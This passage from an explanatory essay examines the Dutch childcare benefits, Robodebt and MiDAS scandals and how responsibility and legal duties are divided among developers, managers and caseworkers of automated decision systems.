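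This conclusion covers only how caseworkers treated people who ended up with the same result. The office did not examine whether the model had selected the right people or whether caseworkers had been right to cut their benefits. Because it drew the same number of files from both groups for each outcome, such as a stopped or an increased benefit, the sample can't show whether the applicants selected by the model lost their benefit more often. The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable because caseworkers had checked most of those people shortly before. The office also did not compare how often the authority applied the label for intent or gross negligence, which followed 12 per cent of the childcare applications that the model selected.

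Even so, the study makes it hard to blame the model for most of the scandal. By January 2024 the government had recognised as victims about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model had flagged. By the end of 2025 it had recognised a total of 43,753 victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament. On these figures, the model had flagged about one in eight victims. The true share may be higher, since some of the victims recognised after January 2024 had probably been flagged too, but most victims seem to have come under suspicion in some other way.

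An accurate model would not have protected these parents from full repayment and, if anything, would have exposed more of them to it by finding more mistakes. Careful caseworkers could have helped some parents keep their benefit by sending reminders and explaining which document was missing. But a caseworker who correctly found that a parent had paid €200 too little still had to apply the full-repayment rule.

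The discrimination is a separate harm, because the model subjected people without Dutch nationality to more checks, whatever those checks found. Careful caseworkers could not have prevented this, since they saw an application only after the model had selected it. It is unclear whether an accurate model would have prevented it. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators, which suggests that nationality may have added nothing to its accuracy. However, the government says it cannot reconstruct the selections.

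Redress had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which just over €1.7 billion went to parents through the two main compensation schemes. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000. A third of all recognised victims, 14,805 parents, were wrongly turned down at a quick first test and gained recognition only after a full assessment.

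### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had no learned model, and its basic data were mostly correct. The error was a division.

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds an annual figure. When the reported earnings did not match this figure and the person did not supply better evidence, Robodebt spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and recalculated the benefit as if those averages were the real earnings.

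A person who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and draws benefits for the other half, earns A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, the first A$100 of fortnightly earnings does not reduce it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
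|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due after averaging | Not claimed | A$100 |

The scheme would calculate that she had received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850. She had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. Averaging also halved her earnings for the months she worked, but that didn't reduce the debt, because she had claimed no benefit in those months.

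A second person who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed benefits for half the year and hid the wages really would owe A$5,850. The annual figure is the same for both people, so a mismatch is a reason to ask for payslips, much as a face recognition match is a reason to look for other evidence.

From 2004, Australian officials used computer matching to find about 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the highest-risk ones. The new scheme began replacing this manual work in July 2016 and could issue 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes for years so far back that the tax office no longer expected them to have kept their records. By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million on the programme and recovered A$785 million.

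Officials had also received legal warnings. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had doubted that averaged debts were lawful in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2018 a law firm's draft advice found no legal basis for them, but the department never had the draft completed. The government conceded this in court only in November 2019. In May 2020 it announced that it would repay 470,000 debts.

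The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings in March 2026. The NACC found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in another department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme. The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

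An accurate calculation would have prevented the false debts, but it needed fortnightly earnings figures. The tax office did not have these, so somebody had to collect them from recipients or employers. Careful caseworkers would also have prevented the false debts by doing this, provided that they could insist on payslips before raising a debt. Fixing the calculation and using careful caseworkers are therefore almost the same remedy in this case, and the government had removed the people who could have supplied the missing figures.

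Dishonesty at senior levels does not fit either question. It may explain why the scheme started and why it lasted so long, but nobody can know whether truthful information would have led cabinet ministers to reject the proposal in 2015 or the Ombudsman to stop the scheme in 2017.

In June 2026 a federal judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that A$475 million of this will compensate about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. It also reports that the scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. An earlier settlement in 2021 did not account for what the royal commission later uncovered. According to SBS News, some victims went without food or died by suicide because of the scheme.

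### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud by benefit claimants. Five claimants later sued two contractors and several officials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes software that was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and followed fixed rules, called logic trees. With details from another ruling in the case, *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, the process went like this:

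1. MiDAS compared benefit records with wages reported by employers. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter, MiDAS divided it by 13 and treated the claimant as having earned that amount every week.
2. If someone seemed to have earned wages while receiving benefits, MiDAS sent a questionnaire by post or to an online account. The email telling people to check their account did not mention fraud.
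3. If no answer arrived within 10 or 14 days, MiDAS recorded a finding of deliberate fraud. It did the same for certain answers, such as "I needed the money", even if the person had denied giving false information on purpose.
4. The agency demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. If the person did not pay, it could take tax refunds and part of their wages.

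The first step made the same mistake as Robodebt, nearly three years earlier and over a shorter period. The third step had a different problem, because state law defined fraud as an intentional misrepresentation and MiDAS could not establish intent. Not answering a questionnaire was poor evidence of intent, since the system looked back over six years and many questionnaires went to people who had moved or no longer used their accounts.

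Some people who did respond fared little better. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that he protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015 it reviewed what he had sent, declared its findings void and returned the money.

### What the error rates measure

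The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it from the state's first review, and the Associated Press (2017) specified that it covered about 22,000 cases decided by the computer alone. In the federal lawsuit the figure appears only as an allegation. The agency's final count, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers nearly three times as many cases and includes those in which staff took part:

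| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These cases exclude 4,955 that people had already resolved by appealing. The percentages imply that the agency reversed about 44,000 findings. That is consistent with the University of Michigan's (2024) figure of 40,000 wrongly accused people, although the agency counted cases and some people had more than one.

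Investigators may not have halved the error rate, because nobody assigned cases to them at random, and the cases they received may have been stronger or weaker to begin with. Reversal also did not always mean that the claimant had been paid correctly. The agency says that most of the people cleared in the final review had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. If so, the software often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud.

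An interim report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for the reversals. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many did not. Some of these claimants may have hidden earnings, but the agency lacked adequate evidence of it. Only 5 per cent of the reversals involved a finding that there had been no overpayment.

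A case could also count as having "staff involvement" if an employee had only opened it or clicked to record that a questionnaire had not come back. In one case an employee typed in a man's old answers, and about four hours later the automatic process closed the case with a finding of fraud. Staff who made the decision themselves applied the same logic trees as the software. The 44 per cent is therefore closer to the error rate of people carrying out the program's instructions by hand than to that of people deciding carefully.

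The records differ on how many findings the computer made alone. The final review gives 40,195 of 62,784, or 64 per cent. In the federal case, the agency estimated that about 14.8 per cent of all findings had potentially come from what the claimants called "auto-adjudication". The figures are probably based on different definitions, but the court record doesn't reconcile them.

Missing data may have added to the errors. Records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press*, and described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, indicate that a data-import fault often left MiDAS without information it needed. It is unclear how many findings this affected.

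### Would a reviewer have helped in Michigan?

One of the contractors, the consulting firm CSG, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also recommended averaging wages when employers did not reply, and it wanted to change a culture in which, it said, staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh. So the review it proposed might have been weak, but the agency chose a system that could reach a finding without any examiner.

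Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, another ruling in the case, notes that the record does not show which director he advised. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month a federal official warned her that "the determination may not be made by an automated system", and she replied that the agency had found no such limit in the regulations.

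Using real weekly wages in the first step would have prevented the findings caused by averaging, but it would not have helped a claimant who had made an honest mistake about her earnings and never saw the questionnaire. Because she had been overpaid, an accurate calculation would still have flagged her, and she would then have been labeled a fraudster for not replying. A careful examiner could have telephoned her or noticed that the post office had returned the letter. The law already required proof of intent, so the examiner could have cleared her of fraud without any change in the benefit's rules, which the Dutch caseworker could not have done.

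By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages from the state, which then settled for $20 million. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), the settlement class could include only people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, about 17 months after MiDAS went live.

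### The answers for each harm

The three cases involve at least five distinct harms, and the answers differ even within a single case. "Yes" means the harm would probably still have occurred.

| Harm | With an accurate system? | With careful deciders? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: extra checks on people without Dutch nationality | **No answer from the record.** The government cannot reconstruct the selections | Yes. Caseworkers saw only the applications already selected and not the reasons |
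| Netherlands: full repayment for small errors | Yes, and possibly for more parents | Yes for many. Reminders and explanations would have spared some, but **the record does not show how many** |
| Australia: false debts from averaged income | No | No, if caseworkers had to obtain payslips first |
| Michigan: findings based on averaged wages | No | No, if examiners had to obtain weekly wages. Staff who followed the logic trees made the same mistake |
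| Michigan: fraud findings based on silence or a ticked answer | Yes, wherever the overpayment was real | Probably not, but **the record contains no test** of examiners who were free to judge intent |

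## Who is responsible when several faults combine

Many people contributed to Michigan's false fraud findings. The agency chose the logic trees, contractors built the software, employers sent quarterly wage totals instead of weekly ones, and some staff applied the same rules by hand. Asking who was responsible can mean four different things.

Someone is causally responsible for a harm if something they did or failed to do helped cause it. An employer who sent a quarterly total is responsible in this sense even though they did nothing wrong. Someone is morally responsible, as the term is used here, if it would be fair to blame them. Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty the law imposes, such as paying damages, and it can fall on someone who is not to blame.

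Accountability is a relation between people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a tribunal or a parliamentary committee. The forum can question, judge and perhaps penalise the actor.

These ideas overlap in ordinary speech, and philosophers still disagree about where one ends and another begins, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. But one can apply without another. A minister who resigns over an error she could not have known about has been held accountable, though she may not deserve blame. A manager who hid a bad test result and then retired deserves blame, but may never have to answer to anyone.

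### Control and knowledge

*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, an essay by the philosopher Trystan Goetze on the Blog of the APA, sets out the usual conditions for blame. A person must have controlled the actions that caused the harm and must have been in a position to know what she was doing. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) applies nearly the same test to government officials, holding them responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Both conditions come in degrees, and in the invented benefit office the developer, the managers and the caseworker each meet them only partly, in different ways.

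The developer chose the label and the training method, but the office set the threshold and decides what happens after a flag. The developer can test the software on old claims to estimate how many claimants it will wrongly flag and from which groups, though not which individuals. If the developer skips that test, it can't use its ignorance as an excuse. Its position is harder when it builds on other people's work. Cooper and colleagues describe developers who adapt another company's large, general-purpose model to a narrow task, often without clear information about what the original was suitable for.

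The managers have the most control over the consequences, because they set the threshold and the number of minutes reviewers get for each file, and they decide whether a flag stops a payment. They may know little about the model, especially if the vendor keeps its workings secret. But they are often the only people who can see both what the software flags and what the reviewers do with the flags.

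The caseworker signs the letter, so she appears to have the most control, but she has very little if she is given only a score and five minutes to decide. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a system for Austria's employment service that required staff to explain why they disagreed with its assessment of a job seeker, but not why they agreed. Writing the explanation used up time they could have spent with the job seeker. The paper argues that "responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." This principle limits the responsibility of a caseworker who has five minutes, but it does not excuse one who has the whole file and an afternoon to read it, yet signs without doing so.

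### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson called this difficulty, which is much older than software, "the problem of many hands". He rejects the two usual answers to the question of who is responsible.

One approach is to blame whoever is at the top. But a minister can't control everything her department does, and when she announces that she takes full responsibility, people tend to stop asking who did what. The other approach is to blame the organisation, or everyone in it equally. In Michigan, blaming everyone equally would make Stephen Geskey, who testified that he had advised against the logic trees, as much to blame as whoever ignored him. Philosophers also dispute whether a group can deserve blame separately from its members, as the Stanford Encyclopedia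 of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* explains. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks this dispute has little practical importance. A state can fine an organisation either way, and individual officials will have to respond.

His own answer is to keep asking about individuals' responsibility and examine their excuses one at a time. Several of these excuses are also common in cases involving automated decisions.

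Officials in a large office can often truthfully say, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," because one official can easily replace another. But if this excuses one of them, it excuses all of them, and nobody is responsible.

An adviser can still be responsible for harm when someone else makes the final decision, and the adviser's share of the responsibility depends on how much influence the advice had. A developer's excuse that its score is one input among many is therefore weak if reviewers approve nearly every flag.

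A manager who says "I didn't know" is still responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if she did not foresee the particular one. Such mistakes are likely when staff have strong reasons to finish quickly.

People who say "I had no choice" usually had some choice, but a limited one. A Dutch caseworker, for example, had to apply the full-repayment rule but could still have sent the reminder that the law required.

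Investigators sometimes deliberately avoid these questions. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 announced that it would not assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson accepts that this was an understandable political calculation but argues that it made the report less useful to later officials. By contrast, Australia's royal commission on Robodebt referred six people for investigation.

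In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She defined blame in terms of causation and fault, and described four barriers that keep people from answering for harms they are to blame for. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited these barriers for systems that learn from data.

The first barrier to assigning responsibility is the problem of "many hands", meaning that many people and companies contribute to one system. Companies divide the work among teams, the teams use modules from other companies, and the finished program depends on other programs. When something fails, it can also be unclear whether the code or the hardware caused it. The second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented. The third is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet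 in a shooting. The fourth is ownership without liability, where a company keeps its rights in the software while its licence terms disclaim responsibility for what the software does.

Learned models make the excuse about bugs more plausible, because some errors are unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects skin cancer and is right 94 per cent of the time in tests. If it does as well in use, its developers can say that they expected all its mistakes. If it does much worse, they may still call the drop a bug instead of admitting that they tested it badly. But an expected error rate doesn't fully excuse the mistakes, because somebody decided that 6 per cent was acceptable and can be asked to justify that decision.

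### Why the shares don't add up

Under the usual test, a fault is causally responsible for a harm if the harm would not have happened "but for" that fault. In the earlier example of a benefit office that serves two groups, faults in the model and the review together produce 294 excess wrongful findings in group B, and repairing either fault alone would remove 196 of them. The test therefore attributes 196 findings to each fault, for a total of 392, which is 98 more than the two faults produced.

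The arithmetic is correct. The test counts 98 people twice, because either repair alone would have saved them.

It can also count too few. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 100 people, and caseworkers following the same bad rules would have refused the same 100 by hand. Fixing only the software or only the caseworkers' rules would save nobody, so each fault's share is zero, even though fixing both would save all 100. Thompson adopts a modified test for such cases from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, had no other sufficient act been present. This test correctly identifies both faults as causes, but each now has a share of 100.

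An office that wants shares that add up has several ways to get them. In the original example they mostly give an even split of 147 each, because the two faults are equally large. Suppose instead that the model wrongly flags 15 per cent of honest claimants in group B, not 10, and everything else stays the same. The excess is then 490:

| Way of counting | Model | Review | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What repairing each fault alone would remove | 392 | 294 | 686 |
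| What each fault would cause if the other part were sound | 196 | 98 | 294 |
| The model's fault first, then what the review's fault adds | 196 | 294 | 490 |
| The review's fault first, then what the model's fault adds | 392 | 98 | 490 |
| Average of the two orders | 294 | 196 | 490 |
| "But for" shares, scaled down to fit the total | 280 | 210 | 490 |

Counting the harm each fault adds, one fault after the other, gives the right total but assigns all the harm the two cause jointly to whichever comes second. Averaging over both orders avoids this. Economists call the result the Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of joint work. It splits the joint harm equally, but only by convention, since nothing about the two faults shows that half belongs to each.

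All of these figures also depend on what counts as a sound review, so someone must first judge what the reviewers owed the claimants. The example took its standard from the reviewers' record with group A, where they cleared 80 per cent of the wrong flags. If they should have cleared 90 per cent in both groups, the review's averaged share of the excess in the original example rises from a half to nearly two-thirds, even though nobody's conduct has changed.

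### From a causal share to a share of blame

Even if people agreed on how much each party contributed to a harm, that would not settle how much blame each deserves. Thompson uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between the causal conditions of an outcome and the one condition that people cite as its cause. Which condition people cite depends partly on what they were entitled to expect. An oil company's executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but if he neglected his duty, it can be right to name his failure as one of the most important causes.

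Two developers could each discover that their model flags group B too often. If one told the office and recommended a delay, while the other left the problem out of the manual, their causal shares would be identical, but the second would be much more to blame. The manager who cut the time for each review from an hour to five minutes doesn't appear in the table because it divides the harm among faults, not people.

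Blame and compensation can also follow different rules. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) says that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of the compensation. An office could pay every wronged claimant in full and decide later who was to blame.

Thompson also thinks that in the worst organisational failures, the blame individuals deserve doesn't account for all of the harm. The 98 joint findings in the two-group example are a small version of this, because nobody can foresee them by looking at only the model or only the review. Whether anyone is to blame for them depends on whether it was somebody's job to look at both.

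### Matthias's responsibility gap

When several people contribute to a harm, each may bear some of the blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias makes the more radical argument that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. He starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, its operator is responsible for what it does. If its brakes fail, the operator is excused because she did not have enough control over it. A machine that keeps changing what it does upsets this arrangement, because even the manufacturer can't write a reliable manual for it.

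The argument has three premises:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she has enough control over it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can, in principle, predict the behaviour of a machine that learns in use.
3. Society will not give up such machines.

It follows that these machines will cause harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

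The second premise applies to fewer systems than it might seem. Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules. The hospital software and Rotterdam's welfare model learned from data, but a developer can test such a model between rounds of training. The premise fits best where a system trains repeatedly on the results of its own decisions, as in predictive policing. Even there, Ensign and colleagues proved in advance where the feedback loop would lead.

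A defender could reply, correctly, that nobody can predict which claimants even a fixed model will get wrong. But then the first premise looks too strong, because responsibility doesn't require foreseeing each output. A manager who suspended a benefit whenever a die came up six could not predict who would lose money, but nobody would excuse her for that reason, because she knew that about one claimant in six would and she chose to roll the die. Developers and deployers can usually foresee the kinds of error a model will make and roughly how common they are, provided they run the tests. The argument seems to work only if "prediction" means foreseeing each output in one premise and foreseeing the kinds and frequency of errors in the other.

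The third premise is at least partly false. Rotterdam suspended its welfare model and Amsterdam dropped one after a pilot, although Matthias wrote that giving up such machines "is not a realistic option".

### Replies to the gap

One critic of Matthias, Daniel Tigard, objects in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) to treating responsibility as a single status with fixed entry conditions. He describes it as a flexible process that people can extend to new technology. This plausibly describes how people behave, but it may not satisfy a claimant who can direct her complaint only at the software, which can't apologise or compensate her.

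In 2022, Peter Königs challenged people who believe in responsibility gaps to say more precisely when the gaps occur and to explain why they would be bad. Developers can have an incentive to be careful even if nobody can blame them, because a state can fine them or make them pay compensation without first proving that they deserve blame. This counts against the common answer that gaps are bad because they would make developers careless.

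Kiener (2025) sees a "responsibility abundance", with numerous agents responsible for the same harm, where Matthias sees nobody responsible. The combined faults in the benefit office support Kiener's view, because the developer, the head of review and the managers could each have prevented much of the excess. In practice, however, each of them can blame the others.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that some are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and letting a machine decide can spare a person the burden of having chosen. This argument might apply to a hospital with one ventilator and two patients who need it, but it hardly applies to a benefit office that has wrongly accused someone, because there was a right answer and the office missed it.

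A real gap in responsibility may remain when everyone has been careful. Even if the model and the review both meet group A's standard, 98 honest claimants in each group receive a wrongful finding. The managers expected about that many and accepted it. If they were justified in accepting it, nobody deserves blame, but each of those claimants still needs an explanation and their money back.

Goetze proposes that developers and deployers should take responsibility in such cases, much as parents do when their child breaks a neighbour's window. They would apologise, explain the decision and repair the damage, without admitting to a fault of their own. They should also replace any system whose decisions they can't explain. Goetze acknowledges that the theory needs more detail. One important gap is who should apologise when the developer, the managers and the caseworkers are all connected to the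 error, since each may wait for another to do it.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that "the" responsibility gap is really four gaps, and that machine learning is only one of their causes:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved don't understand their own part well enough to explain it to others, like the Dutch caseworkers who could not see what had raised a score.
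- A public accountability gap exists when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. The Dutch government, which says it cannot reconstruct the model's selections, has left one.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm. It can arise if a developer regards errors as the reviewers' problem and the reviewers regard them as the developer's.

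Closing one gap in responsibility does not necessarily close another. Officials were culpable for Robodebt, but the government did not concede until 2019 that the debts had no legal basis.

### Blame on the nearest person

The anthropologist M. C. Elish was concerned more with blame falling on the wrong person than with blame disappearing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash. That part protects the driver, but an operator who serves as a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the people behind it by taking the blame.

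One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light in the control room had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. The operators and the pilots did make serious errors, so Elish's argument is about how much of the blame they should bear.

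The benefit scandals fit the idea of a crumple zone only loosely. In Australia, the inquiries concentrated on senior officials, and in all three countries the claimants suffered most from the errors. The face recognition arrests fit better, because the lawsuits in North Dakota and Kentucky each name a detective. But if a detective ignored a rule against relying on a match alone, it is fair to blame him, and calling him a crumple zone would be misleading.

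An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that the people near an automated system also do the daily corrective work that prevents most failures, and that the software gets the credit. Allegheny County's hotline workers did this kind of work when they investigated families whose scores were wrongly low.

Blame can also shift from the person to the software. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the state gave them a recommendation, perhaps because they could blame it if a decision turned out badly. Adensamer and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, which suggests that people can shift blame for a bad outcome more easily after delegating the task to a machine than to another person.

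### Whom lay people blame

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three online experiments with a total of 1,153 people in the United States. Participants read about a harmful decision by an AI system and rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the system, its developer and its user each deserved. The "user" was the organisation that had deployed the system.

In the first experiment, a company's system rejected a job applicant called Taylor. In the other two, a hospital's system classed Taylor, an emergency room patient, as non-critical. After an eight-hour wait, she either received medication or died. Depending on the version, the system gave no reason for its decision, an ordinary reason such as a lack of experience, or a discriminatory reason such as Taylor being a woman.

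Participants heavily blamed both the developer and the user, a hospital, in every version. A discriminatory reason mainly increased blame for the developer, while the death of the patient, Taylor, mainly increased blame for the hospital. In the third experiment, the discriminatory reason accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in blame for the developer not explained by other factors, and 1 per cent for the hospital. Taylor's death accounted for 3 per cent for the developer and 8 per cent for the hospital.

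Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. The developer decides how the system reasons, and the hospital decides how to use it. But the hospital did the same thing whether Taylor lived or died, so control and knowledge alone don't explain why the outcome increased its blame.

How much participants blamed the system itself depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Those who did blamed it about as much as the developer and the user, and those who rejected the idea gave it almost no blame. Participants who stressed the machine's part in the decision blamed the developer slightly more than others did. This is some evidence against Nissenbaum's worry that the machine becomes a scapegoat, at least when people can blame everyone at once. Participants could do so here because the ratings, like the "but for" shares, did not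 have to sum to a fixed total, whereas a jury or a newspaper might have to choose whom to blame.

The experiments also tested whether explaining a system's decisions shifts blame toward humans or toward the system. Many people want explanations so that others can trace responsibility back to a human. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) had argued that explanations might instead make the system look like an agent that deserves blame. Neither effect appeared, and an ordinary explanation left blame for the system, the developer and the user roughly unchanged. The experiments did not test the paper's other concern, that an explanation of what people could have done differently may suggest that they had control over the decision and so make them seem partly to blame for it.

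The study can't show whether moral crumple zones exist, because the systems in its stories made decisions without a recruiter or nurse to approve them. A better test would add a nurse who accepted the system's classification after 30 seconds, and measure whether her involvement reduced the blame placed on the hospital and the developer.

### Assigning duties beforehand

Because blame is hard to divide after harm occurs, an organisation can try to assign duties beforehand. Adensamer and colleagues first describe three ways a new system can disrupt those duties. Staff acquire tasks they were not trained for, such as questioning a statistical model when their old job was to assess claims. Some remain responsible for decisions but have no authority to change the system that shapes those decisions. And some duties go to nobody, which the researchers call a "responsibility vacuum".

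In the problem of many hands, a group is responsible but its members can't work out their individual shares. A responsibility vacuum arises when the organisation never gave anyone the task. A vacuum is easier to fix, because a manager can assign the task.

They built an online tool called VerA to find such problems. An organisation lists everyone involved with the system and states who decides whether to adopt it, who develops it, who fits it into existing work, who uses it, and who looks after security, data and evaluation. It also states who must deal with each kind of failure, who is authorised to stop or change the system, and which channels exist for complaints. VerA then compares the answers. If the benefit office made its caseworkers responsible for incorrect use but allowed only the vendor to change how the system works, VerA would flag the mismatch. It would also flag any task that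 had been assigned to nobody and any evaluator who has other duties in the same project.

The pandemic prevented the planned case studies, so the researchers consulted academics and representatives of Austrian employers and workers instead. Nobody has shown that offices using VerA harm fewer people. The tool also relies on honest answers, and recording who is responsible doesn't give more time to a caseworker who has five minutes per file.

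Thompson proposes a similar remedy on philosophical grounds. He would appoint specific people to watch for defects in the organisation's structure and to change it or recommend changes, rather than only look for the people who caused the last failure. If the appointees neglect this work, they will clearly be to blame for the next failure, however many others contribute to it. They would need both independence and detailed knowledge, which are hard to combine because people often learn how an office really works from colleagues they have befriended. Thompson acknowledges the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more people.

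Both proposals could still miss a combined fault. The benefit office might assign one independent evaluator to test the model and another to test the review. Under VerA, there would be no vacuum, because both tasks have an owner. But even if both evaluators did their work well, nobody would be responsible for the 98 joint findings. To prevent that, the office has to make someone responsible for counting the wrongful findings in each group after review, and give that person the authority to change the model, the review or both.

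## Whether the law places duties on the right party

Unless a law requires it, an office might never make anyone responsible for counting the errors that remain after review. Laws on automated decisions tend to place each duty on one party, and the choice of party reflects a view of where harm begins. A legislature that fears unattended software will require a human to make the decision, one that blames bad data will regulate the developer, and one that blames careless use will regulate the deployer.

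### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The article covers fixed rules as well as learned models, so it would apply to a system like Michigan's MiDAS, which made fraud findings automatically.

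Human review can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that the review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. But a claimant can't easily find out how long her caseworker spent on the file.

The UK has since loosened its version of the rule. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, explain that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automated decisions by default unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. People keep the right to information, to human intervention and to contest the decision, but only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement", which ministers have the power to define. A company can therefore avoid these safeguards by adding a reviewer. But if the reviewer's overrides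 disadvantage an ethnic group, the company may face a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further by regulating the quality of human oversight as well as its presence. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts CVs or scores borrowers, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. According to the Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the Act's term for the developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret and reverse its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

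*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the benefit office decides how quickly a caseworker must clear files. Making users aware of the bias also has limits, since the lesson on it in Skitka's flight experiment did not reduce errors of omission.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for face recognition and other remote biometric identification, which is that nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate, even though wrongful arrests are the best-known harm from this software. Two people who compare the same blurred frame with the same photograph may also make the same mistake.

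### Green's objection to oversight duties

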